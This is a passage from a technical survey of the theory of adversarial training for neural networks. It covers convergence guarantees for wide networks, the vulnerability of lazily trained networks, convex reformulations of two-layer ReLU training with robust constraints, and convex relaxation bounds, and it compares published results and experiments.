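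The result depends strongly on how far apart the inputs are, because of the exponent $1/\Gamma$. For random inputs in high dimension, $s$ is about 1.22. With a radius of 0.05, 50,000 examples and $\rho=0.1$, $(n/\rho)^{1/\Gamma}$ is then about 14,000. If the closest two inputs are only 0.5 apart, it is $3\times10^{28}$. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 CIFAR-10 images and found most of them well separated. They suggest dropping the few close ones from the training set and counting them as errors.

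### What a supplied attack hides

The theorems in both papers take the attack as given. It can be any rule that returns an allowed change to the input, and the theorems bound the loss only on the changes that this rule finds. If the rule never changes the input, they bound the ordinary training loss. A network can have a low loss against one attack and still fail against another, as when PGD completely defeated the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM.

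The bound would cover the true robust loss if the attack were exact. But finding the worst change to an input is NP-hard in general for ReLU networks, and the polynomial running times don't include the time the attack takes. Both results also apply only to the training examples, so they don't show that the network is robust on new ones.

### The objection that lazy networks stay vulnerable

A network whose weights stay close to their random starting values may be unable to become robust. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks whose weights $w_r$ each stay within $C/\sqrt m$ of their starting values, for some constant $C$. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, with high probability over the random start, all such networks have a robust error of at least 90% at an l2 radius of order $1/\sqrt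 d$, up to logarithmic factors, and a single gradient step finds the attack.

Random initialization leaves the network vulnerable to small input perturbations. At initialization, the output is of order 1 but its gradient with respect to the input has length of order $\sqrt d$, so moving the input by a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ can change the output's sign. Moving each of the $m$ units by $C/\sqrt m$ during training changes the output by at most $C$, since each unit's contribution is scaled by $1/\sqrt m$. This change is too small to cancel the steep random function that the network starts from.

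The theorem requires a width $m$ between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. With constants of 1, such a width exists only when $d$ is at least about three million, so for small images the evidence comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks to tell MNIST zeros from ones, with inputs of length 1, and kept each unit's weights close to their starting values. With 1,000 units, robust accuracy dropped sharply to 0 once the perturbation radius passed about $5/\sqrt d$. With $d=784$ and a perturbation radius of 0.2, letting each unit's weights move slightly further than $25/\sqrt m$ from their starting values made the networks completely robust to PGD.

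The convergence theorems hold despite this objection, because they compare training with the best weights in a ball. But they are of little use if the ball contains no robust network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existence assumption of Gao and colleagues may be false, and say the differences between the two settings may not matter.

One difference does matter. In the two-layer network that Gao and colleagues use, the units start in pairs with the same $w_r$ and opposite signs $a_r$, so the starting output is exactly 0 and there is no steep random function to cancel. Take any linear classifier $v$ of length 1. Shift the positive unit of each pair by $cv$ and the negative one by $-cv$, with $c=C/\sqrt m$. With ReLU units, the pair contributes

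$$\sigma(w_r\cdot x+c\,v\cdot x)-\sigma(w_r\cdot x-c\,v\cdot x),$$

up to the factor $1/\sqrt m$. Since $\sigma$ never decreases, this is either 0 or has the same sign as $v\cdot x$. The network therefore classifies exactly as $v$ does, provided at least one pair responds to the input. If some linear classifier withstands the attack, a robust network lies within the small region that Wang and colleagues studied, but around a paired start.

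The objection does not apply to the result of Zhang and colleagues, for a different reason. After their network is rescaled to the same starting weights, its units may move by order $R/m^{1/6}$, about $m^{1/3}$ times as far as $C/\sqrt m$. Its small output weights also shrink the random function. The objection therefore rules out robustness under one common definition of lazy training, with independent random units, but not for every network that is almost linear in its weights.

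### Test error and when to stop

Proving that a network is robust on new data also requires bounding the gap between training and test loss. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, do this for two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay near their initial values, extending an earlier result of theirs with Ziwei Ji on ordinary training. Their proof allows noisy labels and general perturbation sets, but it assumes that the attack always finds the worst perturbation and that training stops once the weights have moved a set distance.

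Under these conditions, the robust test loss gets as close as desired to the lowest that any function can achieve. For $n$ training examples, one choice that works is a width of $\sqrt n$, $n$ training steps and an output multiplied by $n^{-1/6}$. With a million examples, that means 1,000 units, a million steps and a multiplier of 0.1. The multiplier shrinks the random starting function as the dataset grows.

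Li and Telgarsky need the width to grow more slowly than $n$ because, under attack, their bound on the gap between training and test loss grows with the width. More width always helps in the theorems of Gao and Zhang, but those theorems bound only the training loss. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training with a weaker attack such as PGD could give a similar guarantee.

A classifier can have nearly optimal robust loss without having nearly optimal robust error. Suppose the inputs $-1$ and $1$ are equally likely, both labels are equally likely at each, and the adversary can move either input to the other. Always predicting the same label gives a robust error of 1/2, which is the lowest possible. A classifier that scores 0.001 at $1$ and $-0.001$ at $-1$ has almost the lowest possible robust logistic loss, but the adversary can always make it wrong. Raising the decision threshold from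 0 to 0.002 makes it always predict the same label, which lowers its robust error to 1/2. Li and Telgarsky prove that with the best threshold, the excess robust error is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess robust logistic loss.

Early stopping can even make ordinary training robust. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study regression with the kernel limit of wide ReLU networks, using a paired start. If the true function has $s\ge1$ derivatives (in an averaged sense) and the adversary moves test inputs by at most $\varepsilon$, no method can guarantee a squared error of smaller order than

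$$\varepsilon^2+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Early-stopped training on unchanged data reaches this rate when the function's smoothness matches the kernel's. If training instead continues until the model fits noisy data exactly, the error under attack grows without bound as $n$ increases. The dimension is fixed here, so the result doesn't conflict with the vulnerability that Wang and colleagues found at radii of order $1/\sqrt d$ in high dimension.

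Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, ask what happens when adversarial training of a very wide network runs for a long time. Instead of a norm bound, they limit the attack through its step size. With the squared loss and the linear approximation, the attack multiplies the network's error on example $i$ by a factor

$$\exp(k_i\,\eta_i\,S),$$

where $k_i$ is the squared length of the input gradient at the start, $\eta_i$ the attack's step size and $S$ its duration. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training in which some examples learn faster than others. Eventually all the examples fit exactly, and the network ends up at the same function as without an attack. Fu and Wang see this as the main cause of robust overfitting.

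Their conclusion depends on the modified attack. It follows the gradient of the squared loss, which is zero once the model fits an example exactly, so the attack then has no effect on that example. FGSM fails in the same way at $w=1$ in the one-weight example. An exact adversary would keep pushing the model away from the ordinary solution.

Fu and Wang also turned their formula into a method for infinitely wide networks. The method chooses the learning speeds of the examples by testing on attacked validation images. They trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked at l-infinity radius 4/255. For five-layer fully connected networks, robust accuracy was 29.0% with this method, 28.7% with adversarial training of a finite network and 16.2% for the infinitely wide network without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore helps even when the network is exactly linear in its weights,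 though all three accuracies are low.

### An attack with its own guarantee

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analyse both the attack and the training, for networks of any width. Their network has one trained hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output $t$ for positive $t$ and $\lambda t$ for negative $t$, with $0<\lambda\le1$. They assume that some linear classifier separates the data with margin $\gamma$, and that the attack's l2 radius $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\gamma$.

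Mianjy and Arora also change the loss that the attack maximises. PGD usually climbs $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the margin. The slope of this loss is almost zero when the network is confidently right, so PGD's steps are tiny. They reflect the loss about the origin and climb $-\ln(1+e^{z})$ instead, which raises the size of the slope at $z=5$ from 0.007 to 0.993. Both functions decrease as the margin grows, so the same input maximises both, and only the path to it changes. In their experiments the reflected loss had no significant effect on the trained models' test performance.

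Their guarantee for PGD bounds the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. At the worst allowed input, this probability is at most twice its value at the input PGD finds, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of attack steps. The analysis of training then resembles the Perceptron argument. After any attack the data still have a margin of $\gamma-\varepsilon$, and every unit has a slope of at least $\lambda$, so the updates keep moving the weights in a useful direction.

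For inputs of length at most 1, training from weights near zero needs at most about

$$\frac{64(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\lambda^2\rho^2}$$

steps, each on a new example, to bring their measure of robust error below $2\rho$. For $\gamma=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda=0.8$ and $\rho=0.05$, this is 4.8 million steps. Each step also includes a PGD attack of order $\varepsilon^2/\rho$ steps, which gives a total of order $\varepsilon^2/\big((\gamma-\varepsilon)^2\rho^3\big)$. That count treats the size of the weights as constant. As the weights grow, the attack needs more steps, and the worst-case total is of order $1/\big((\gamma-\varepsilon)^4\rho^5\big)$, or about $2\times10^{14}$ with the same numbers.

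This measure of robust error is weaker than the usual one because it counts an example only if some allowed change to the input brings the margin below $-b$, when the weights have total length 1 and the output weights are $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The threshold $b$ must be at least $2\varepsilon(1-\lambda)$, because units that switch sign between the current input and the worst one can cause an error of that size in PGD.

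The adversary can lower this margin by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ is at most $1/2$, then $b$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so no input that the network classifies correctly can count as an error. For such slopes, which include the ones people normally use, the theorem guarantees only what ordinary accuracy would. Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking the output weights can make $b$ as small as desired, but this shrinks the margins by the same factor. The guarantee holds in full only for $\lambda=1$, where the network is linear.

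A more useful lemma in the same proof bounds how often an attack succeeds on new data, for any slope and any attack. With an exact attack, it would bound the true robust error, though a linear classifier could achieve the same in this setting.

Other work goes beyond lazy training and linearly separable data. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* analyses two-layer networks with smooth activations without assumptions about the data distribution. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora) shows that, under an assumption about the data distribution, adversarially trained networks that fit their training data exactly can still be robust on new data. Exact fitting is therefore not always as harmful as in the kernel regression of Hou and colleagues.

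### Hidden convexity

Another approach starts from the fact that the usual losses are convex in the prediction function even when they are not convex in the weights. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, use this hidden convexity for games between two neural networks. Their main tool is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A function $F$ satisfies it with constant $\mu>0$ if

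$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F(\theta)\|_2^2\ \ge\ \mu\big(F(\theta)-\min F\big)\quad\text{for all }\theta.$$

Every stationary point is then a global minimum. If $F$ is also smooth, gradient descent with a suitable step size reduces the excess loss by at least a fixed factor at each step.

In the two-weight network, the gradient of the ordinary loss $(vw-1)^2$ has squared length $4(v^2+w^2)(vw-1)^2$, so the inequality holds at each point with $\mu=2(v^2+w^2)$. This is 4 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the saddle point $(0,0)$. The factor 2 is the strong convexity constant of the loss as a function of the output, and $v^2+w^2$ measures how strongly the output responds to the weights. In general, $v^2+w^2$ is replaced by the square of the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

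A game with objective $\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)$, in which one player chooses $\theta$ to minimise it and the other chooses $\phi$ to maximise it, satisfies the two-sided condition if the inequality holds for each player while the other's choice stays fixed. For the maximiser, it reads

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal L\|_2^2\ge\mu'\big(\max_{\phi'}\mathcal L(\theta,\phi')-\mathcal L(\theta,\phi)\big).$$

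Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that when two sufficiently wide two-layer networks play against each other by alternating gradient steps, they stay in a region where both Jacobians are well conditioned and converge exponentially fast to a saddle point of the game, which is a Nash equilibrium. For $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, the required width is of order $n^3/d$, up to logarithmic factors and the strong convexity constants. Ignoring those factors, 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs would require about $4\times10^{10}$ units.

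Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention adversarial training as a motivation, but their theorems don't cover training against bounded input perturbations. In their main theorem, the two players choose the weights of separate networks. In another, they choose the inputs to two random networks with fixed weights. In adversarial training, the defender chooses the weights of a network and the adversary changes the inputs to that same network.

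They also assume that the game has a saddle point, which adversarial training does not always have. If a game has a saddle point, the loss is the same whichever player chooses first. In the one-weight example the order changes the loss, so that game has no saddle point.

The table compares the results, with $\rho$ as the target accuracy.

| Result | Network and width | Main assumptions | Attack in training | Conclusion |
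|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, deep | ReLU, order $R^9H^{16}/\rho^7$ and at least $d^2$ | Projection into a ball around the start | Supplied | Training loss under that attack within $\rho$ of the ball's best robust loss |
| Gao and colleagues, two-layer | Smooth, order $R^4/\rho^2$; $R$ can be exponential in $d$ | Robust function in the kernel's space | Supplied | Training loss under that attack below $\rho$ |
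| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\rho)^{1/\Gamma}$ | Inputs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart | Supplied, l2 | Training loss under that attack below $\rho$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, about $d^{2.4}$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | Independent random start, units within $C/\sqrt m$ of it | Any | Robust test error of at least 90% at l2 radius of about $1/\sqrt d$ |
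| Li and Telgarsky | Two-layer ReLU, for example $\sqrt n$ | Early stopping | Exact | Robust test loss approaches the best possible |
| Hou and colleagues | Kernel limit of deep ReLU networks | Fixed dimension, smooth target, early stopping | None | Best possible rate of regression error under attack |
| Fu and Wang | Smooth, infinite width | Squared loss, attack limited by step size | Gradient flow | Long training ends at the ordinary solution |
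| Mianjy and Arora | Two-layer leaky ReLU, any width | Linear separation with margin above $\varepsilon$ | PGD on the reflected loss | Few test errors with a margin below $-b$ |
| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Two two-layer networks, order $n^3/d$ | Strongly convex and concave in the outputs, saddle point exists | None; the opponent is another network | Convergence to a saddle point |

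## Can the training of a small network be rewritten as a convex program?

The usual losses are convex in a network's outputs but not in its weights, so describing the network differently might restore convexity. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, found an exact description that does this for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. For $n$ training examples, it requires a width of at most $n+1$, far less than the lazy-training theorems require.

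Start with ordinary training and a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\min_{u,\alpha}\ \frac1n\sum_{k}\ell\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x_k),\,y_k\Big)+\frac\beta2\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\big).$$

Three steps turn this into a convex problem:

1. Doubling $u_j$ and halving $\alpha_j$ leaves the network's function unchanged, so the cheapest version of each unit has $\|u_j\|_2=|\alpha_j|$. With $v_j=|\alpha_j|u_j$, the unit contributes $\pm\max(0,v_j\cdot x)$ and costs $\beta\|v_j\|_2$.
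2. Each unit is on for some training inputs and off for the others. This list of on and off states is its activation pattern. For a fixed pattern, the unit's output on the training data is linear in $v_j$, and linear inequalities keep $v_j$ consistent with the pattern.
3. Two units with the same pattern and sign can merge by adding their vectors. The outputs on the training data stay the same, and the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms.

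One vector $v_i$ per pattern $i$ is therefore enough for the units with positive output weights, and one vector $w_i$ for those with negative ones. Let $d_{ik}$ be 1 if pattern $i$ is on for example $k$ and 0 otherwise. The new problem is

$$\min_{v,w}\ \frac1n\sum_k\ell(\theta_k\cdot x_k,\,y_k)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big),\qquad \theta_k=\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i-w_i),$$

subject to $(2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i\cdot x_k\ge0$ and $(2d_{ik}-1)\,w_i\cdot x_k\ge0$ for every pattern and example.

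On example $k$ the network acts as a linear model with weights $\theta_k$, and the examples share these weights through the patterns. The problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the network's output. In the original weights, convexity fails because the units can be reordered, but that is no longer possible here because each pattern has a fixed position.

Each nonzero $v_i$ in the solution becomes a unit with $u=v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}$ and $\alpha=\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}$, and each nonzero $w_i$ becomes a unit with a negative $\alpha$. Pilanci and Ergen prove that the two problems have the same minimum if the network has at least as many units as the convex solution has nonzero vectors.

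### Three points and six patterns

A small example has three training inputs, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and units of the form $\max(0,ax+b)$, where $b$ acts as the weight of a second input that always equals 1. As $x$ increases, a unit switches on or off at most once, at its kink $x=-b/a$. It therefore can't be on only at the middle point or off only there, which leaves six of the eight possible on/off patterns. The table shows where the kink may lie. The last two columns also require that the unit not switch when an adversary moves any input by up to the radius.

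| State at −1, 0 and 1 | Kink, no attack | Kink, radius 0.3 | Kink, radius 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off, off | Outside −1 to 1 | Outside −1.3 to 1.3 | Outside −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Off, off, on | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Nowhere |
| Off, on, on | −1 to 0 | −0.7 to −0.3 | Nowhere |
| On, on, on | Outside −1 to 1 | Outside −1.3 to 1.3 | Outside −1.6 to 1.6 |
| On, on, off | 0 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | Nowhere |
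| On, off, off | −1 to 0 | −0.7 to −0.3 | Nowhere |

With targets 0, 0 and 1 and no attack, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is $\max(0,x)$, a single unit with $v=(1,0)$.

### Adding the adversary

The linear formula for a unit is correct only while the unit keeps its pattern. If a change to an input switches the unit, the convex objective and the network's real loss can differ, and a damaging change can look harmless. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, therefore require every unit to keep its pattern over the whole perturbation ball. By the dual-norm calculation, this means for an l-infinity attack that

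$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,v_i\cdot x_k\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and the same for $w_i$. The network is then linear inside the ball around each training input, so the closed forms for linear models apply with $\theta_k$ in place of $w$. The robust hinge loss and robust squared loss on example $k$ are

$$\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,\theta_k\cdot x_k+\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(|y_k-\theta_k\cdot x_k|+\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big)^2.$$

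Both are convex in the variables, and the resulting problems are second-order cone programs. Bai and colleagues derive a similar program for the logistic loss. For other attack norms, the dual norm replaces the l1 norm.

For any network that satisfies the constraints, the objective equals the network's robust objective, including the penalty. But the constraints exclude every network with a unit that switches inside some ball, so the program's minimum is an upper bound on the minimum of the original robust problem. The two minimums are equal if the network is wide enough and some optimal robust network has no unit that switches inside a ball. At radius 0 no unit can switch inside a ball, and the program reduces to Pilanci and Ergen's.

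The three-point example shows both cases. Suppose the penalty is negligible, the targets are 0, 0 and 1, and the loss is squared. At radius 0.3, a network can stay at 0 up to $x=0.3$, rise to 1 at $x=0.7$ and stay there. The program permits both kinks and the robust loss is 0, so the bound is exact. At radius 0.6, the program allows no kink between the points, so it can only fit a straight line. The best line is about $0.29(x+1)$, with an average robust loss of 0.20. The true minimum is 0.17, reached by a network that rises from 0 at $x=-0.4$ to 0.5 at $x=0.4$ and is flat elsewhere. The program excludes this network because both of its kinks lie inside the ball around the middle point.

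Bai and colleagues include every pattern that some allowed change to the data could produce, of which there may be up to $2^n$. In the example at radius 0.6, the adversary can swap the order of two inputs, which makes the pattern "on only at the middle point" possible. But the extra patterns are useless. The constraint must also hold when the adversary changes nothing, and its right-hand side is positive for any nonzero $v_i$ that depends on the input, so the vectors for patterns that don't occur on the original data must be zero. As the radius grows, fewer patterns are usable, and eventually the program trains a linear model.

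### Too many patterns to list

If the data matrix has rank $r$, the number of patterns on $n$ training inputs is at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For the three points this gives 6, because the constant input raises the rank to 2. At fixed rank, the count grows like $n^{r-1}$, so the program is tractable for data with few inputs. When the rank equals $n$, all $2^n$ patterns can occur. Pilanci and Ergen bound the solution time of standard methods by a multiple of $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$ for $d$ inputs. They note that no method can avoid exponential growth in $d$ unless P = NP, even for networks with two hidden units.

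Bai and colleagues therefore sample patterns by drawing random weight vectors and recording which training inputs each one switches on, both before and after random changes to the data. They then solve the program with only these patterns. One of their theorems implies that, with 600 examples, about 12,000 sampled patterns are enough to ensure, with 90% confidence, that one more random pattern would have at most a 10% chance of lowering the loss. The theorem doesn't limit how much a rare but useful pattern could lower the loss.

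In a test on 40 random points with two inputs, the training loss barely improved beyond about 128 sampled patterns. Bai and colleagues compare this with an upper bound of 11,239 patterns. But the formula above gives at most 80 patterns for two inputs, or 1,562 if the network also has an offset. The sample therefore covered a much larger share of the possible patterns than their comparison suggests, and perhaps all of them.

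### Did solving the convex problem make networks more robust?

Bai and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from ships on 600 CIFAR-10 images, each shrunk to 147 numbers, with the hinge loss and an l-infinity radius of 10 (presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale). They sampled 36 patterns, although up to about $10^{143}$ can occur on such data, and the sampling theorem gives no guarantee for so small a sample. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, also tested the method on 581 breast-tumour records with five inputs each, using a radius of 0.12 and 120 patterns.

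| Data | Training | Unchanged inputs | FGSM attack | PGD attack | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and ships | Ordinary, gradient descent | 79.6% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| Birds and ships | Ordinary, convex | 81.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Birds and ships | On PGD examples | 76.6% | 62.5% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| Birds and ships | Robust, convex | 78.4% | 67.0% | 66.8% | 0.651 |
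| Tumours | Ordinary, gradient descent | 81.1% | 57.8% | 52.8% | 0.414 |
| Tumours | Ordinary, convex | 79.8% | 43.4% | 31.1% | 0.243 |
| Tumours | On PGD examples | 81.4% | 75.8% | 74.0% | 0.696 |
| Tumours | Robust, convex | 80.0% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 0.966 |

On the images, the convex program was about four points more accurate under PGD attack than PGD training. Its objective was also lower, even though it is only an upper bound on the best robust objective. So if the two networks were equally wide, PGD training stopped well short of the best robust objective. Two earlier methods that relax only the inner maximisation reached 58.7% and 40.5% accuracy under PGD attack.

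On the tumour data, the gain was under two points against PGD, with no gain against FGSM. The convex program took 38 seconds and PGD training took 143. But the convex solution's hinge objective was 0.966, barely better than the 1 that a network gets by always outputting 0. This is likely because each unit's boundary cannot cross the box around any of the 581 records, which limits how nonlinear the network can be.

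This restriction makes the gain on the images hard to interpret, because the gain could come from better optimisation or from forcing the network to be linear around every training image. The comparison doesn't include a robust linear classifier, which would have been a useful baseline and which a linear program can train exactly.

Minimising the ordinary training loss more thoroughly did not help. On the images it reduced accuracy under PGD from 46% to 0.4%. Bai and colleagues also trained networks to separate 11,809 handwritten 2s and 8s from MNIST, without an attack and with 24 patterns:

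| Method, squared loss | Test accuracy | Training loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 98.9% | 422 | 74 s |
| General convex solver | 71.0% | 1.1 | 14,879 s |
| Specialised convex method, 10 rounds | 98.9% | 223 | 802 s |

The specialised method, known as ADMM, splits the problem into parts that are simple to solve and solves them in turn, over and over. It converges to the global minimum if it runs for long enough, but Bai and colleagues got better results by stopping it early, since the exact solution overfitted the training data.

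### Polynomial units and l2 attacks

The bound becomes exact if the network uses a quadratic activation instead of ReLU. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses $\sigma(t)=0.09t^2+0.5t+0.47$, which approximates ReLU. It requires $\|u_j\|_2=1$ for every unit and adds the penalty $\beta\sum_j|\alpha_j|$.

A positive unit then contributes the matrix $\alpha_j(u_j,1)(u_j,1)^\top$. Let $Z$ be the sum of these matrices over the positive units, and $Z'$ the corresponding sum for the negative ones, with $|\alpha_j|$ in place of $\alpha_j$. Both are positive semidefinite. Divide $Z$ into blocks, with $Z_1$ for the inputs, $Z_2$ for the cross terms and the number $Z_4$ in the corner. If $\tilde Z=Z-Z'$, the network's output is

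$$f(x)=0.09\,x^\top\tilde Z_1x+0.5\,\tilde Z_2\cdot x+0.47\,\tilde Z_4,$$

which is linear in $Z$ and $Z'$. The penalty becomes $\beta(Z_4+Z_4')$. The unit-length condition becomes a linear equation: the diagonal entries of $Z_1$ must add up to $Z_4$, and likewise for $Z'$.

Burak Bartan and Mert Pilanci had shown that any positive semidefinite matrix satisfying this equation can be split back into as many units as its rank. A width of $2(d+1)$ is therefore always enough, and there are no patterns to list.

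The network can be written as a degree-2 polynomial classifier, so the S-lemma gives the exact worst case under an l2 attack. Robust training with the hinge loss then becomes a semidefinite program with one large matrix constraint per training example. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that, for a wide enough network, this program has the same minimum as the original robust problem. Unlike the program for ReLU networks, it does not restrict how the network behaves inside the perturbation balls.

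They solved the program for two small datasets and attacked the results with FGSM under the l-infinity norm, although training had used the l2 norm. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, the robust and ordinary networks both scored 99.3% on unchanged inputs. Both scored 86.4% at an attack radius of 0.5, but at 0.9 the robust network scored 76.4% and the ordinary one 15.0%. On the Ionosphere radar data, robust training lowered accuracy on unchanged inputs from 83.1% to 80.3% and raised accuracy at radius 0.25 from 52.1% to 64.8%. When the training radius on the cancer data rose above about 2.3, the model predicted the same class for every input.

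These comparisons leave out PGD training, so they show that the robust program beats ordinary training but not that exact optimisation beats approximate adversarial training. FGSM can also miss the worst input perturbation for a quadratic classifier, so the true robust accuracies may be lower than those reported.

For larger problems, Kuelbs and colleagues replace the exact solver with Adam, using 500 sampled patterns and penalties in place of the ReLU program's constraints. They report that constraint violations stay negligible if the weights start at zero. They used this method, and a similar one for polynomial units, to retrain the last two layers of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained another network with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding flat parts of the loss surface.

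| Network | Images for the last layers | Unchanged inputs | l-infinity 2/255 | l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All | 94.0% | 38.6% | 17.0% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | All | 92.8% | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| Robust ReLU layers | All | 92.0% | 67.6% | 40.1% |
| Robust ReLU layers | 1% | 93.5% | 38.9% | 16.8% |
| Robust polynomial layers | 1% | 93.4% | 55.8% | 30.8% |

The polynomial layers did much better than the ReLU layers when data were scarce. But the robust programs protect only against changes to the features that enter the last layers, and a small change to the pixels can change those features a lot because the earlier layers were trained in the ordinary way. The attack was also probably weak, since the ordinary network kept 17% accuracy at 8/255, whereas the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues tested kept 3.5% under PGD at the same radius.

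### Better patterns and deeper networks

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, warn that convex programs built on random patterns can do much worse than stochastic gradient descent, so they take the patterns and output signs from a trained network instead. That network satisfies the convex program's constraints, so the convex solution can't have a higher training objective than the network. Earlier versions of this idea gave each pattern both signs, which doubled the number of units and made the comparison with the original network unfair.

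Yin and Lesage-Landry apply the method to training with a penalty on how fast the network's output can change. In tests on small regression datasets, with 100 hidden units and PGD attacks, it had the lowest median error on only some of the datasets. The method doesn't carry over directly to the robust program of Bai and colleagues, because a network trained on PGD examples will usually have units that switch on or off inside some ball, and such a network isn't an allowed starting point.

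*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses sampled patterns to fit models to people's preferences and says that sampling loses nothing under mild conditions. In the form that Yin and Lesage-Landry study, however, the condition is that the sample contains all the patterns of an optimal network, which they consider impractical because nobody knows those patterns beforehand.

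Restricting the weights is another way to reduce the number of patterns. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that each unit uses few inputs, which makes exact convex training possible on larger datasets. In the bird and ship data, for example, units that use only two of the 147 inputs could produce at most about 13 million patterns. Similarly, a convolutional filter that covers nine pixels has only nine weights, so for the simplest convolutional networks Pilanci and Ergen's bound has $r=9$ regardless of image size.

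Convex programs also exist for some deeper networks. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives them for convolutional networks with two or three layers, and Bai and colleagues show how to add robust constraints. With two ReLU layers, the variables must cover combinations of patterns from both layers, so the programs grow even faster.

For deep networks without activation functions, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives an exact convex program for the ordinary squared loss, and its size doesn't depend on the depth or the number of examples. However, the program isn't tractable, because it optimises over a cone of matrices for which testing membership is NP-hard in general. Reduced-rank regression, a classical method, already solves the same training problem directly.

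## What is gained by replacing the worst case with a bound or a penalty?

The exact robust loss of a deep ReLU network is too hard to compute. One alternative is to relax the constraints on the adversary so that its problem becomes easy to solve, in which case training minimises an upper bound on the robust loss. Another is to replace the fixed radius with a penalty on how far the adversary moves the input. Both change the function of the weights that training minimises, which can help or hurt.

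### A triangle for each unit

Only the ReLU units make the adversary's problem nonconvex, since everything else in the network is linear in the activations. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, therefore loosen the rule for each unit. Suppose that a unit's input $t$ stays between $l$ and $u$ for every allowed change. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit is linear over that range and needs no loosening. If $l<0<u$, the unit's graph is a bent line, and the smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$:

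$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge t,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

The relaxed adversary may pick any output $z$ inside the triangle, which includes every output that an allowed change to the input can produce. It minimises the correct class's lead over a rival by solving a linear program. If the minimum lead is positive against every rival, no allowed change causes an error. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the minimising point may not correspond to any real input.

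Solving a linear program with a variable for every unit, for every example and rival, would be far too slow for training. But any feasible solution of the dual problem also gives a valid bound, and one backward pass through the network produces such a solution:

1. Start at the output with the combination of scores that defines the lead.
2. Go back through the layers, multiplying by the transposed weights. At each unit, keep the value if the unit is always on, set it to 0 if the unit is always off, and multiply it by $u/(u-l)$ if the unit can switch.
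3. At the input, the result is the weight vector of a linear model. The bound is that model's lead at the original input, minus $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its weights, minus an allowance for the units that can switch.

Running the same procedure on only the first layers gives the limits $l$ and $u$ for the next layer. Wong and Kolter put the bounds for all the rival classes into the cross-entropy, as in the term-by-term bound for linear softmax classifiers, and train on the resulting loss with ordinary gradient steps.

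A network with one unit shows what happens to the weights. Let the input be 0, let the adversary change it by at most 1, and let the margin be $\max(0,x+w)+1$. The unit's input ranges from $w-1$ to $w+1$, and the exact robust margin is $\max(1,w)$. For $w$ between $-1$ and 1 the multiplier in step 2 is $(1+w)/2$, so the bound is

$$1+\frac{1+w}{2}\,(w-1)=\frac{1+w^2}{2}.$$

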